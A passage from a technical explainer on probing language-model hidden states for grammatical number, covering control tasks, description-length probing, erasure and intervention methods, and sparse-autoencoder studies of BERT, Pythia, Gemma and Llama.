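Testing on unseen nouns answers that question more directly. The control probe's accuracy falls to about 50%, because its labels were set by coin toss and can't be predicted for a new noun. If the number probe's accuracy falls from 96% to 60%, it had mostly memorised its training nouns. If its accuracy stays near 96%, it has found something that plural nouns share.

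A linear probe needs this test too. Wei and colleagues' 150 training nouns, for instance, have 300 singular and plural forms. BERT-base's hidden states have 768 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to separate 300 points under almost any assignment of two labels. In practice each noun produces many slightly different states, which makes memorisation harder, but even a linear probe could still memorise many of the labels for such a short list.

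Testing a probe on unseen nouns doesn't block every shortcut. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained a number probe on Pythia-410M, using the hidden state of the last word before the verb. All their sentences contained one to four attractors. The probe scored 93%, but a baseline that saw only the last word, without the model, scored 84.7%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 66.9%. The last word is probably so informative because attractors differ in number from the subject, so a plural noun just before the verb means the subject is singular. This shortcut works equally well with new nouns. Adding sentences in which the other nouns match the subject in number would remove it.

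### What to randomise

The right control depends on which shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning leads to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the study's main layers outperformed the second control, so they detected more than position.

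Other recent studies shuffle the labels of individual examples. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 0.968 and an accuracy of 0.499 with shuffled labels, and calls the difference of 0.469 selectivity. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity differently. Once the labels are shuffled, "keys" may be labelled plural in one sentence and singular in the next, so the probe has no consistent label to memorise for the word. With two balanced labels, the control will score about 50% however well the probe can memorise. Shuffling can expose unbalanced labels or test examples that have leaked into the training set, but it can't detect a probe that has learned a list of nouns.

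The nationality study partly addresses this gap with a classifier that uses only the surface text and scored 0.371. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses a text-only classifier, based on sequences of three to five characters, and keeps whole types of scenario out of the training set, which is equivalent to testing a number probe on unseen nouns.

| Possible shortcut in a number probe | Control |
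|---|---|
| Memorising the subject nouns | One random label per noun form; unseen nouns in the test |
| Reading the last word before the verb | One random label per last word; a classifier that sees only that word |
| Recognising the sentence frame | Number labels shuffled among sentences with the same frame; unseen frames in the test |

Sentences in other tasks can also contain such shortcuts. In a study of verbs like "promise" and "persuade", the probes were partly detecting which verb the sentence contained.

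### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about grammar, so a probe's accuracy on it must come from the words, the architecture and the probe. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained LSTMs with an untrained one. With all the available probe training data, accuracy on the untrained network was only 3 percentage points below that of the best trained model for part-of-speech tags and 8 points below for a set of 1,327 finer grammatical tags.

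With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough data, the probe memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. During training, a network apparently loses some information about which words occurred and gains information about their grammar.

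An untrained network is a stricter baseline than the random vectors that He and colleagues used, because its vectors still distinguish one word from another. The vector for "keys" is random, but it is the same each time "keys" begins a sentence, so a probe can memorise it. If a number probe at the verb slot scores 90% on a trained model and 85% on an untrained copy, most of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned. On nouns the probe wasn't trained on, its accuracy on the untrained copy should drop to chance, unless the sentences contain another cue.

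### The information is always there

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question of whether a probe found a feature or learned it. They define probing as measuring the mutual information between a feature T and a representation R, which is how much R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The better a probe predicts T, the less it overestimates the remaining uncertainty. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and have no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

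Their argument has a surprising consequence. Processing data can't add information about a feature, so BERT's hidden states contain no more information about it than the sentence S does. But if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which is very likely with vectors of real numbers, one could in principle recover the sentence from them:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

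The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of an untrained network, as long as it also gives different sentences different hidden states.

If the words "The keys to the cabinet" can be decoded from the hidden state, anyone who knows English could use them to tell that the subject is plural. The information is then never completely missing, so a feature-recognition failure has to mean that the state doesn't encode the feature in a form that the rest of the model can use.

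Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers have ease of extraction in mind, and call for a rigorous definition of it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with a mathematical problem. The problem already determines its answer, so training adds no information about the answer, but it can make the answer easier for a limited class of predictors to extract.

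For agreement, the model's architecture suggests which class of probe to use. The output head is linear, so a linear probe is a natural choice for the last hidden state. At earlier layers, a linear probe may miss information that later layers use, because those layers can perform nonlinear operations on the state. But a large neural network is too powerful a probe, because it may compute grammatical number from the words in a way that no later layer does.

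Another technical objection to control tasks is that they assume only the probe can explain success on random labels. Those labels can be predicted from word identity, which the representation supplies. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaces the separate classifier with trained prompts, encountered this problem. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Control accuracy thus depends on both the probe and the representation, so selectivity is easiest to interpret when one of them stays fixed.

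### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message length also has to include the bits needed to give him the probe.

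In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to code the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | its hidden states)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A pattern that a probe can learn from a few examples shortens nearly all of the message, while a memorised list helps only after the probe has seen most of the words.

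An invented example with 800 number labels shows the difference:

| Block | Probe that finds a shared feature | Probe that memorises nouns |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 100 | 30 | 95 |
| Next 200 | 50 | 140 |
| Last 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 260 | 415 |

By the last block, both probes predict equally well, so their final accuracy might be identical. The first probe's total is still 155 bits lower.

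In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiments, accuracy was misleading on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. A probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. On the next layer up, it was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. They tried ten probe sizes, and on the lowest layer accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, while the code was always shorter for the real tags.

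A second version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights as well as the labels:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ p(y | h)

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces a new distribution β. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe how β differs from α, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from β. This method also prunes units the probe doesn't need. On the lowest layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones.

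Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On the layer above the word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% with random weights, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively.

For sorting errors, description length is mainly useful for choosing the layer and the type of probe, because it describes a whole set of examples and the two-by-two table requires classifying each one. A short code also doesn't guarantee that the probe learned the intended pattern. In sentences with attractors, for example, a probe can easily learn to predict the opposite of the last noun's number.

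### The best of a hundred probes

When researchers train probes at many positions and layers, the best one will look good even if none has found anything. Suppose 100 probes guess independently on a test of 48 items with two equally common answers. Each probe gets 24 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(48 × ½ × ½) ≈ 3.5. The best of the 100 will get about 32.6 right on average, an accuracy of 0.68.

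A probe that guesses at random has less than a 1% chance of getting 33 or more items right, but among 100 such probes, at least one will do so almost half the time. With 480 items, the best of the 100 would score only about 0.56, so larger test sets help a great deal. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the number of independent attempts but doesn't remove the problem.

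The remedy is to choose the layer and position on one set of sentences and report accuracy on another. On 48 new items, the random guesser that had scored highest would score about 0.50. The choice of layer can also bias a diagnosis of agreement errors. Choosing the layer where the probe is most accurate on the model's errors exaggerates rule-application failures, while choosing the one with the largest accuracy gap between successes and errors exaggerates recognition failures.

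Recent studies still choose layers on their test data. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect whether a medical statement is correct. For each model and writing style, they tested every second layer on 200 statements and reported the best result on those same statements. They then tested the probe from the chosen layer on other exam questions. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a correct statement above an incorrect one, was 0.12 lower on one collection and 0.21 lower on another. Choosing the best layer raises only the original score, so it may explain part of each drop, though probably a small part, because many layers did about as well as the best one.

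If there are too few sentences for a separate set, researchers can repeat the entire search with shuffled labels, retraining the probes each time, and compare the best real score with the best shuffled scores. In simulations with no real effect, Braun (2026, *Excess Separability*) found false positives in up to 9% of cases when resampling the test items with a fixed probe, and in 2% when shuffling the labels and refitting the probe. The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real score beats every shuffled one (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026).

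### When the probe finds nothing

Probes can also miss a feature that is there, which makes rule-application failures look like recognition failures. One reason is that the model may encode the feature nonlinearly. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for the word that each word depends on, a bilinear probe (the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words) found 89.0% of the links, and a network with two hidden layers found 93.9%. They conclude that the simpler probe misses some of the information about sentence structure. However, the larger probe's selectivity was only 1.9, compared with 6.6 for the bilinear probe, so part of its gain may have come from memorisation.

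*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows how a larger probe can make a negative result more convincing. The study examined small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking nested brackets. In one transformer layer, a linear probe scored 56.0% and a probe with a hidden layer scored 52.5%, so the low score was unlikely to be due to using a linear probe.

Too little training data can have the same effect. Zhang and Bowman's probes did worse when trained on 1% of the data, although the hidden states were the same. A small test set adds to the uncertainty. With 48 test items, a probe whose true accuracy is 65% has about a 40% chance of not scoring significantly better than guessing, at the usual 5% level.

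The probe may also have been applied at the wrong position or trained on a different encoding of the feature, as happened when Giulianelli and colleagues applied a probe trained on the subject to later words. The same mismatch may explain the results for rare verbs in the BERT frequency study. Reducing the counts of some of the verbs used to train the verb probe would show whether it can learn to classify rare ones.

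The best safeguard is to test the probe where it should succeed. If it reads grammatical number with 95% accuracy in sentences the model gets right, but 50% in matched sentences the model gets wrong, the layer, position and amount of data can't fully explain the difference. The model could still be encoding number in an unusual form in the second group. Changing the hidden states and observing the verb can help test that.

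### Predicting the hidden state

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of the probe to separate features that tend to occur together. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden state from several features at once, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure how much of the variation in the hidden states it leaves unexplained:

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

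SS_res is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and SS_tot is the total squared variation around the mean. They then leave out one group of features, refit the regression and see how much UV rises. If it rises from 0.40 to 0.43, that group explains 3% of the total variation beyond what the other features explain.

In BERT, leaving out the fixed word vectors, which represent each word's meaning and form, raised UV more than leaving out grammatical features such as part of speech and position in the sentence tree. But leaving out the grammatical features always raised UV too, so BERT's hidden states vary with grammar in ways the word vectors don't explain, which an ordinary part-of-speech probe could not have shown.

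To apply this to number, researchers would have to use the same code for "key" and "keys" and add number as a separate feature. If each noun form had its own code, "keys" would already imply "plural", and leaving out number couldn't raise UV. With a shared code, they could then see whether plural subjects shift the hidden state at the verb slot in a common direction, beyond the differences between nouns.

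A feature that makes a small contribution can still be important. In a speech model that Shen and colleagues had trained to identify speakers, a probe could decode speech sounds from the top layers, although the sounds explained almost none of the variation there. Grammatical number might account for a tiny share of a hidden state and still determine whether the model produces "is" or "are". The method is also observational, its regression is linear, and the size of each contribution depends on how much detail the chosen features capture about the input.

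### The standards in a 2026 review

In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, proposed six standards for probing studies:

1. report results for a control task;
2. use the simplest probe that will do, and justify any extra complexity;
3. test whether the feature affects the model's output, by removing it or by swapping hidden states between inputs;
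4. report the trend across layers as well as the best one;
5. distinguish between encoding a feature and using it;
6. check that the results hold for other random seeds and other divisions of the data.

They also advise against concluding from a low probe score that a model does not encode a feature. They recommend untrained networks and description length as further checks.

For agreement errors, the first standard needs to be more specific. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, a description that also covers shuffling the labels of individual sentences. The list also doesn't mention testing on unseen words or using a separate set of sentences to choose the layer. A study could therefore meet all six standards with a probe that has memorized its test nouns, as long as the study reports the probe's low selectivity.

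## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe that passes every control for memorisation shows that the network encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. But the network may choose the verb form using a different encoding of number, which the probe doesn't read.

Suppose a hidden state holds the subject's number in two components, one that the probe reads and one that the output head reads. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probe's component is plural, but the attractor "cabinet" has made the output head's component singular, so the model produces a singular verb. Because the probe's output is correct, the error counts as a rule-application failure. It is actually a feature-recognition failure, since the verb agrees with the only encoding that affects it and that encoding has the wrong value.

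Researchers therefore need evidence that the model normally relies on the encoding their probe reads. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model might not use it.

### Features that the task doesn't need

A network can encode grammatical number even when number is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained networks on about 102,000 sentence pairs in which both subjects were singular, so number could not help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample in which the subjects' number varied.

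They then trained probes to read the subject's number from the networks' sentence vectors, using different words for training and testing. Guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Trained on varied subjects | Trained on singular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| LSTM, average of its states | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| LSTM, maximum of each component | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| LSTM, last state | 81.5% | 78.9% |

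Probes recovered grammatical number about equally well whether or not it was useful for the training task. Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 67% and 71%, but still hardly differed between the two kinds of training.

The automatic method for finding singular subjects matched the standard labels in only 88% of cases, so the selected data probably still included some plural subjects. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They trained an LSTM to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it far more often than by chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this information.

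These networks are small and predate transformers, and a language model does have a use for grammatical number. But it also needs number to predict words other than verbs. Encoding the plural at "keys" could help a model predict "they" in the next clause, so an accurate probe at "keys" doesn't show that the model's choice of verb form depends on that encoding.

### Erasing a feature

One way to test for use is to remove the feature from the hidden states and see whether the output changes. The standard method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

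1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict number from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every hidden state its component along w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed states and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always giving the more common answer.
5. Run the rest of the model on the changed states and compare its output with the original.

The removal in step 2 is a projection:

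h′ = h − ((w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

Take w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and a plural subject with h = (2, 1, 3). Then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

h′ = (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3)

Now w·h′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the probe can't get anything from this state. But a new probe might. Suppose that a singular subject has the state (−1, −0.5, 3):

| | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|
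| Original state | (2, 1, 3) | (−1, −0.5, 3) |
| After removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | (−0.4, 0.3, 3) |
| After also removing (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |

After one projection, a probe with weights (0.8, −0.6, 0) still separates the two states. The second projection makes them identical. Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions and may need dozens of projections.

### Amnesic probing

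Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this kind of erasure in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical features BERT relies on to predict words. Removing any dimensions loses information, so a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence that BERT uses the erased feature. They therefore compared the drop with the one caused by removing the same number of random directions.

These are their results for masked words, with the erasure applied to the last hidden state, which has 768 dimensions:

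| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4% | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3% | 675 | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 90.7% | 95 | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
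| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase about as accurately as they identified the 12 parts of speech. But erasing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 24 points, while erasing information about phrase starts lowered it by less than one. In the same experiment with visible words, the correlation between a feature's probe accuracy and the drop in BERT's accuracy after erasing it was close to zero. With only six features, though, the test could easily have missed a real correlation.

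The random control is essential for features with many classes, because removing 675 random directions was enough to more than halve BERT's accuracy. For a sixth feature, the grammatical relation between words, the procedure removed every dimension, so the result can't show whether BERT uses that feature.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed too much. They gave BERT the erased feature back as an extra vector and retrained the final step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 66.5%, higher than before the erasure. The true part of speech is a strong hint about a masked word, so this recovery could hide the loss of other information.

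The model may have used a feature in an earlier layer even if it seems unused in the last one. Erasing phrase boundaries had more effect on masked words in the middle layers. The model can also recover an erased feature. When the researchers erased the part of speech of visible words in one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Attention can restore the missing information from other words, so a single erasure may remove it only temporarily.

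The study didn't test grammatical number, and its measure, average word accuracy, isn't well suited to doing so. Most words in a sentence don't depend on the subject's number, so erasing that information might hardly change the average even if the model got every verb wrong.

### Two encodings of number in BERT

Lasri and colleagues solved this problem by measuring the effect of erasure on a task that requires grammatical number. They used the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues and checked whether BERT still preferred the right verb form after they erased number at the subject or at the masked verb.

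Erasing grammatical number at the subject lowered agreement accuracy up to layer 8 but not after that, because the verb slot has by then received the number. Erasing it at the verb slot lowered accuracy only after layer 9, because before that the model can still recover the number from the rest of the sentence. From these and related results, the researchers conclude that the transfer takes place between layers 3 and 8.

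By BERT's middle layers, a probe can read nearly all the number information at the verb slot, but erasing that information does harm only in later layers. BERT can do without the encoding in the middle layers because number information is still reaching the verb slot from elsewhere. It may nonetheless use the encoding when it is intact.

The researchers also found directions separately for nouns, for masked verbs, and for nouns and verbs together, and erased each set in both places:

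| Source of the erased directions | Erased at the subject noun | Erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | Agreement suffers | Little effect |
| Masked verbs | Little effect | Agreement suffers |
| Nouns and verbs together | Agreement suffers | Little effect |

BERT thus encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. In the later layers, the two probe directions are nearly at right angles, so removing one leaves the other intact. In some cases the removal has little effect, which also suggests that removing dimensions alone doesn't explain the damage in the others.

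The last row of the table shows that using a single probe for the whole sentence can be misleading. The probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted number almost perfectly, but erasing its directions at the verb slot hardly affected the verb BERT predicted. High accuracy on a mixed set of words therefore does not show that the probe has found the encoding BERT uses at a particular position.

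The attention-blocking experiments also showed redundancy. Blocking attention in any one layer had almost no effect, whether on the direct route or on all routes from the subject. Blocking all routes had its full effect only when layers 2 to 8 were blocked together. An intervention in one layer can therefore have almost no effect even though the model depends on the information.

### Changing number instead of deleting it

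When accuracy falls to 50% after erasure, the model may have lost the subject's number, or the intervention may have damaged the model in some other way. Changing the encoded number from singular to plural is a more specific test, because a model that uses the encoding should then choose the wrong verb nearly every time.

Hao and Linzen tested this on BERT. They used the erasure procedure to find k directions b₁ to b_k, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and then shifted the hidden states:

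h_new = h − α Σ (b_j·h) b_j

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary erasure, while α = 2 reverses the sign of every component along these directions. In the worked example above, with the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), α = 2 turns (2, 1, 3) into (−0.4, −2.2, 3), and w·h goes from 2 to −2.

One experiment used sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. BERT originally chose the correct form, "is" or "are", in 91.7% of them. After the researchers shifted the hidden states of all words in layer 8 along the directions the probe had found for number, BERT chose the wrong form in 84.6%. Random damage would be unlikely to push accuracy so far below 50%, so this is strong evidence that BERT uses these directions to represent number.

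The figure comes from the strongest setting they tried, with eight directions and α = 5. This flips the sign of each component and makes it four times as large, which may be a bigger shift than number ever produces in ordinary sentences. Weaker settings gave smaller effects with the same pattern.

Changing only the subject's hidden state in layer 8 had much less effect and left accuracy at 57.5%, because in some sentences other words also show the subject's number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the main verb should be singular. For such sentences, shifting the subject's state alone in any layer up to layer 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Here, shifting the subject's state had no effect, and neither did shifting the states of "author" and "admires"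 together, because information about the subject's number had spread to other words as well.

This makes individual errors harder to diagnose. BERT relies on the subject position alone when the sentence lacks the extra cue. When the cue is present, an error could come from number information held elsewhere, even if a probe reads the right number at the subject in both sentences.

Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on 25 BERT models trained from different random starting weights and got similar results. They also checked for side effects by shifting the states of words other than nouns and verbs. Shifting these states along the directions that encode grammatical number made BERT's predictions for these words no worse, while shifting them along eight random directions increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, by a factor of 52.8. The number directions therefore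 seem to carry little else that BERT needs to predict these words.

Their sentences all follow similar patterns, so BERT may use additional cues in ordinary text. They also point out that if the intervention had failed, BERT might still have been using a linear encoding that the procedure missed.

### Plural features in Pythia, Gemma and Llama

Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for number in newer models without training a number probe. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector h as a long list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstruct h from that list:

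z = TopK(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d z − b_d

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible without using labels for singular and plural, so researchers have to work out afterwards which features relate to grammatical number.

To measure what a feature does, Solinsky and Pakhomov compared pairs of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They ran the plural sentence with the feature set to its value in the singular sentence, and the other way round. They summarised the model's verb preference B over 367 pairs of verb forms, based on ln [P(singular form) / P(plural form)]. The effect of making a plural sentence singular is then

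strength = (B after the change − B plural) / (B singular − B plural)

A strength of 0 means that the feature has no effect on the verb, and 1 means that the plural sentence now gets the same verb preference as the singular one. These are the results for the most influential feature in each model's starting word vectors:

| Model | Sentence type | Plural changed to singular | Singular changed to plural |
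|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "The man that the dog sees" | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70m | "The man in the park" | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "The man that the dog sees" | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "The man in the park" | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | "The man that the dog sees" | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | "The man in the park" | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Nearly all the influential features were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. The models seem to mark the plural and treat a noun without this mark as singular. Removing the plural feature from a plural noun had more effect than adding it to a singular one in Pythia and Gemma, but less in Llama.

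If a model treats nouns as singular by default, it would treat a plural noun that has lost its plural mark as singular. The correction for the probe's mistakes therefore could not distinguish missing number information from wrong number information.

Only some of the features that marked plural nouns in Pythia-70m affected verb agreement. A probe trained to separate singular from plural nouns can use any of these features, including those that had no effect on agreement.

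Even if adding a feature changes the verb, that doesn't prove the model normally uses the feature to choose the verb either. Adding one late feature in Pythia after phrases like "The dogs that the cat sees" strongly favoured plural verbs. But in unaltered sentences of this kind, the feature's value depended on whether "cat" was singular or plural, not "dogs", so the model doesn't use it to make the main verb agree with "dogs". For this reason, Solinsky and Pakhomov also required a feature's values to differ clearly between ordinary singular and plural sentences.

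A correctly encoded feature can also affect a verb it shouldn't. When the main subject is plural, Pythia copies a plural feature to all the words of the relative clause. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the feature from "boys" favours the plural. Removing this feature from the last word strengthened the model's preference for a singular verb.

Adding the strengths of different features doesn't give their combined effect. In Pythia, eight features of the starting vectors had strengths between 0.20 and 0.64 for sentences like "The man that the dog sees". These strengths sum to 3.6, though a strength of 1 covers the whole difference between singular and plural, so the features' effects must overlap. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some features that should be one. Their evidence for Gemma and Llama covers only the starting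 vectors, while for Pythia they traced grammatical number through the layers.

### One axis in six models

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* starts from the model's output, looking for directions along which the hidden states vary a lot and to which the model's preference for plural over singular verbs is sensitive. A single direction stood out in the late layers of all six models, even the one with 32 billion parameters.

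The study measures agreement by AUC, which here is the probability that a sentence with a plural subject gets a higher plural-verb score than one with a singular subject. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUC of 0 means that the sentence with the plural subject always gets the lower score.

| Change to the hidden state | AUC in the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only this direction | 0.91 or more |
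| Remove this direction | 0.25 or less |
| Reverse this direction | 0.10 or less |

Removing the direction left the models' accuracy well below chance, so the remaining directions must have made the wrong verb more likely. In one example, reversing the direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

The effect extended beyond the four verb forms used to find the direction. When the reversal was applied as the models wrote longer texts, GPT-2 Medium continued a line from the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal", and Llama-3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have". Sentences' positions along the axis also correlated between models from different families (r between 0.62 and 0.94).

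This is good evidence that the models use the direction. But the method selects for influence on the verb, so the direction may encode the number already chosen for the verb instead of the subject's number. The direction is therefore better suited to finding faults in the final step than to testing whether the model recognised the subject's number.

The same study shows that removing an encoding and reversing it can lead to different conclusions. It also examined sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". At the last word, a group of 7 to 21 directions was enough to produce the right name, and reversing them produced the wrong one. But removing them left performance largely intact, because the models could also get the answer through other layers and positions. So an encoding may fully control the output when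 it is present, even if removing it has little effect.

### Removing too much or too little

An erased direction may contain more than the feature of interest. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe gives some weight to other features even under conditions chosen to favour it. Suppose that in the worked example the first component encodes number and the second encodes whether the noun refers to a living thing. If plural nouns in the training data refer to living things more often than singular nouns do, the probe might learn w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Erasing this direction turns (2, 1, 3) into (0.8, −0.6, 3), which shrinks the first component without removing it and reverses the sign of the second. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, either change could be the cause.

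*Refit the Probe* focuses on erasures that remove too little. Many studies remove only the probe's own direction, then treat a large drop in the model's accuracy as proof that the model needs the feature and a small drop as proof that it doesn't. The paper argues that neither conclusion follows unless a newly trained probe also fails on the changed states.

Its simplest example is a state that contains the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first component, removing that component leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. A model that uses the first component will fail even though y is still in the state, while a model that uses the second will be unaffected.

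The experiments used small networks trained to track nested brackets, sequences of swaps, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Removing one direction left a new probe within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In a transformer that tracked brackets, removing the direction lowered the model's accuracy by almost a third, although a new probe could still recover the answer perfectly.

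Small drops in accuracy were just as misleading. On the other two tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy when one direction was removed. When directions were erased until probes failed or 100 were gone, the models lost 78% to 98% of it in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Erasing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%. Only one run gave clear evidence that the model could do without a feature. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe's accuracy was close to chance, but the model still solved the task.

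A large drop in performance after removing one direction still helps with sorting agreement errors. If removing random directions does much less damage, the model probably depends on something the probe reads, even if a copy of the subject's number survives elsewhere in the state. But the drop doesn't show that the model needs the subject's number at this layer. A small drop doesn't settle either question, because the model may be using the copy.

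Full erasure has its own difficulties. In the bracket task, the procedure removed 100 of the 128 dimensions without making the probe fail completely, and removing 100 random dimensions was also very harmful. In larger pretrained models, new probes fell to chance accuracy in only 4 of 16 cases within the limit of 256 directions. Linear erasure can also leave behind a nonlinear encoding that later layers can use.

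A study from November 2026 shows how these problems affect a current question. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a chatbot will give up a correct answer when the user objects. They then removed it and measured how often the models switched to a wrong answer:

| Model | Accuracy of the direction (AUROC) | Change in switches, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
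|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

All three directions predicted the outcome significantly better than directions found with shuffled labels. Only the most accurate one had a clear effect when removed, and the researchers conclude that a direction's accuracy predicts its causal role better than its statistical significance does. Three models are little evidence for this. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes −4.8, so the effect there could be as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Because the researchers removed only one direction per model, the two models with unclear results may still use this information.

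### When a model represents number

Showing that a model represents number takes more evidence than showing that a probe can read number from its activations. In *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023), Harding proposed that a pattern of activations represents a feature in a given task if the pattern carries information about the feature, the system uses this information for the task, and the pattern can misrepresent the feature.

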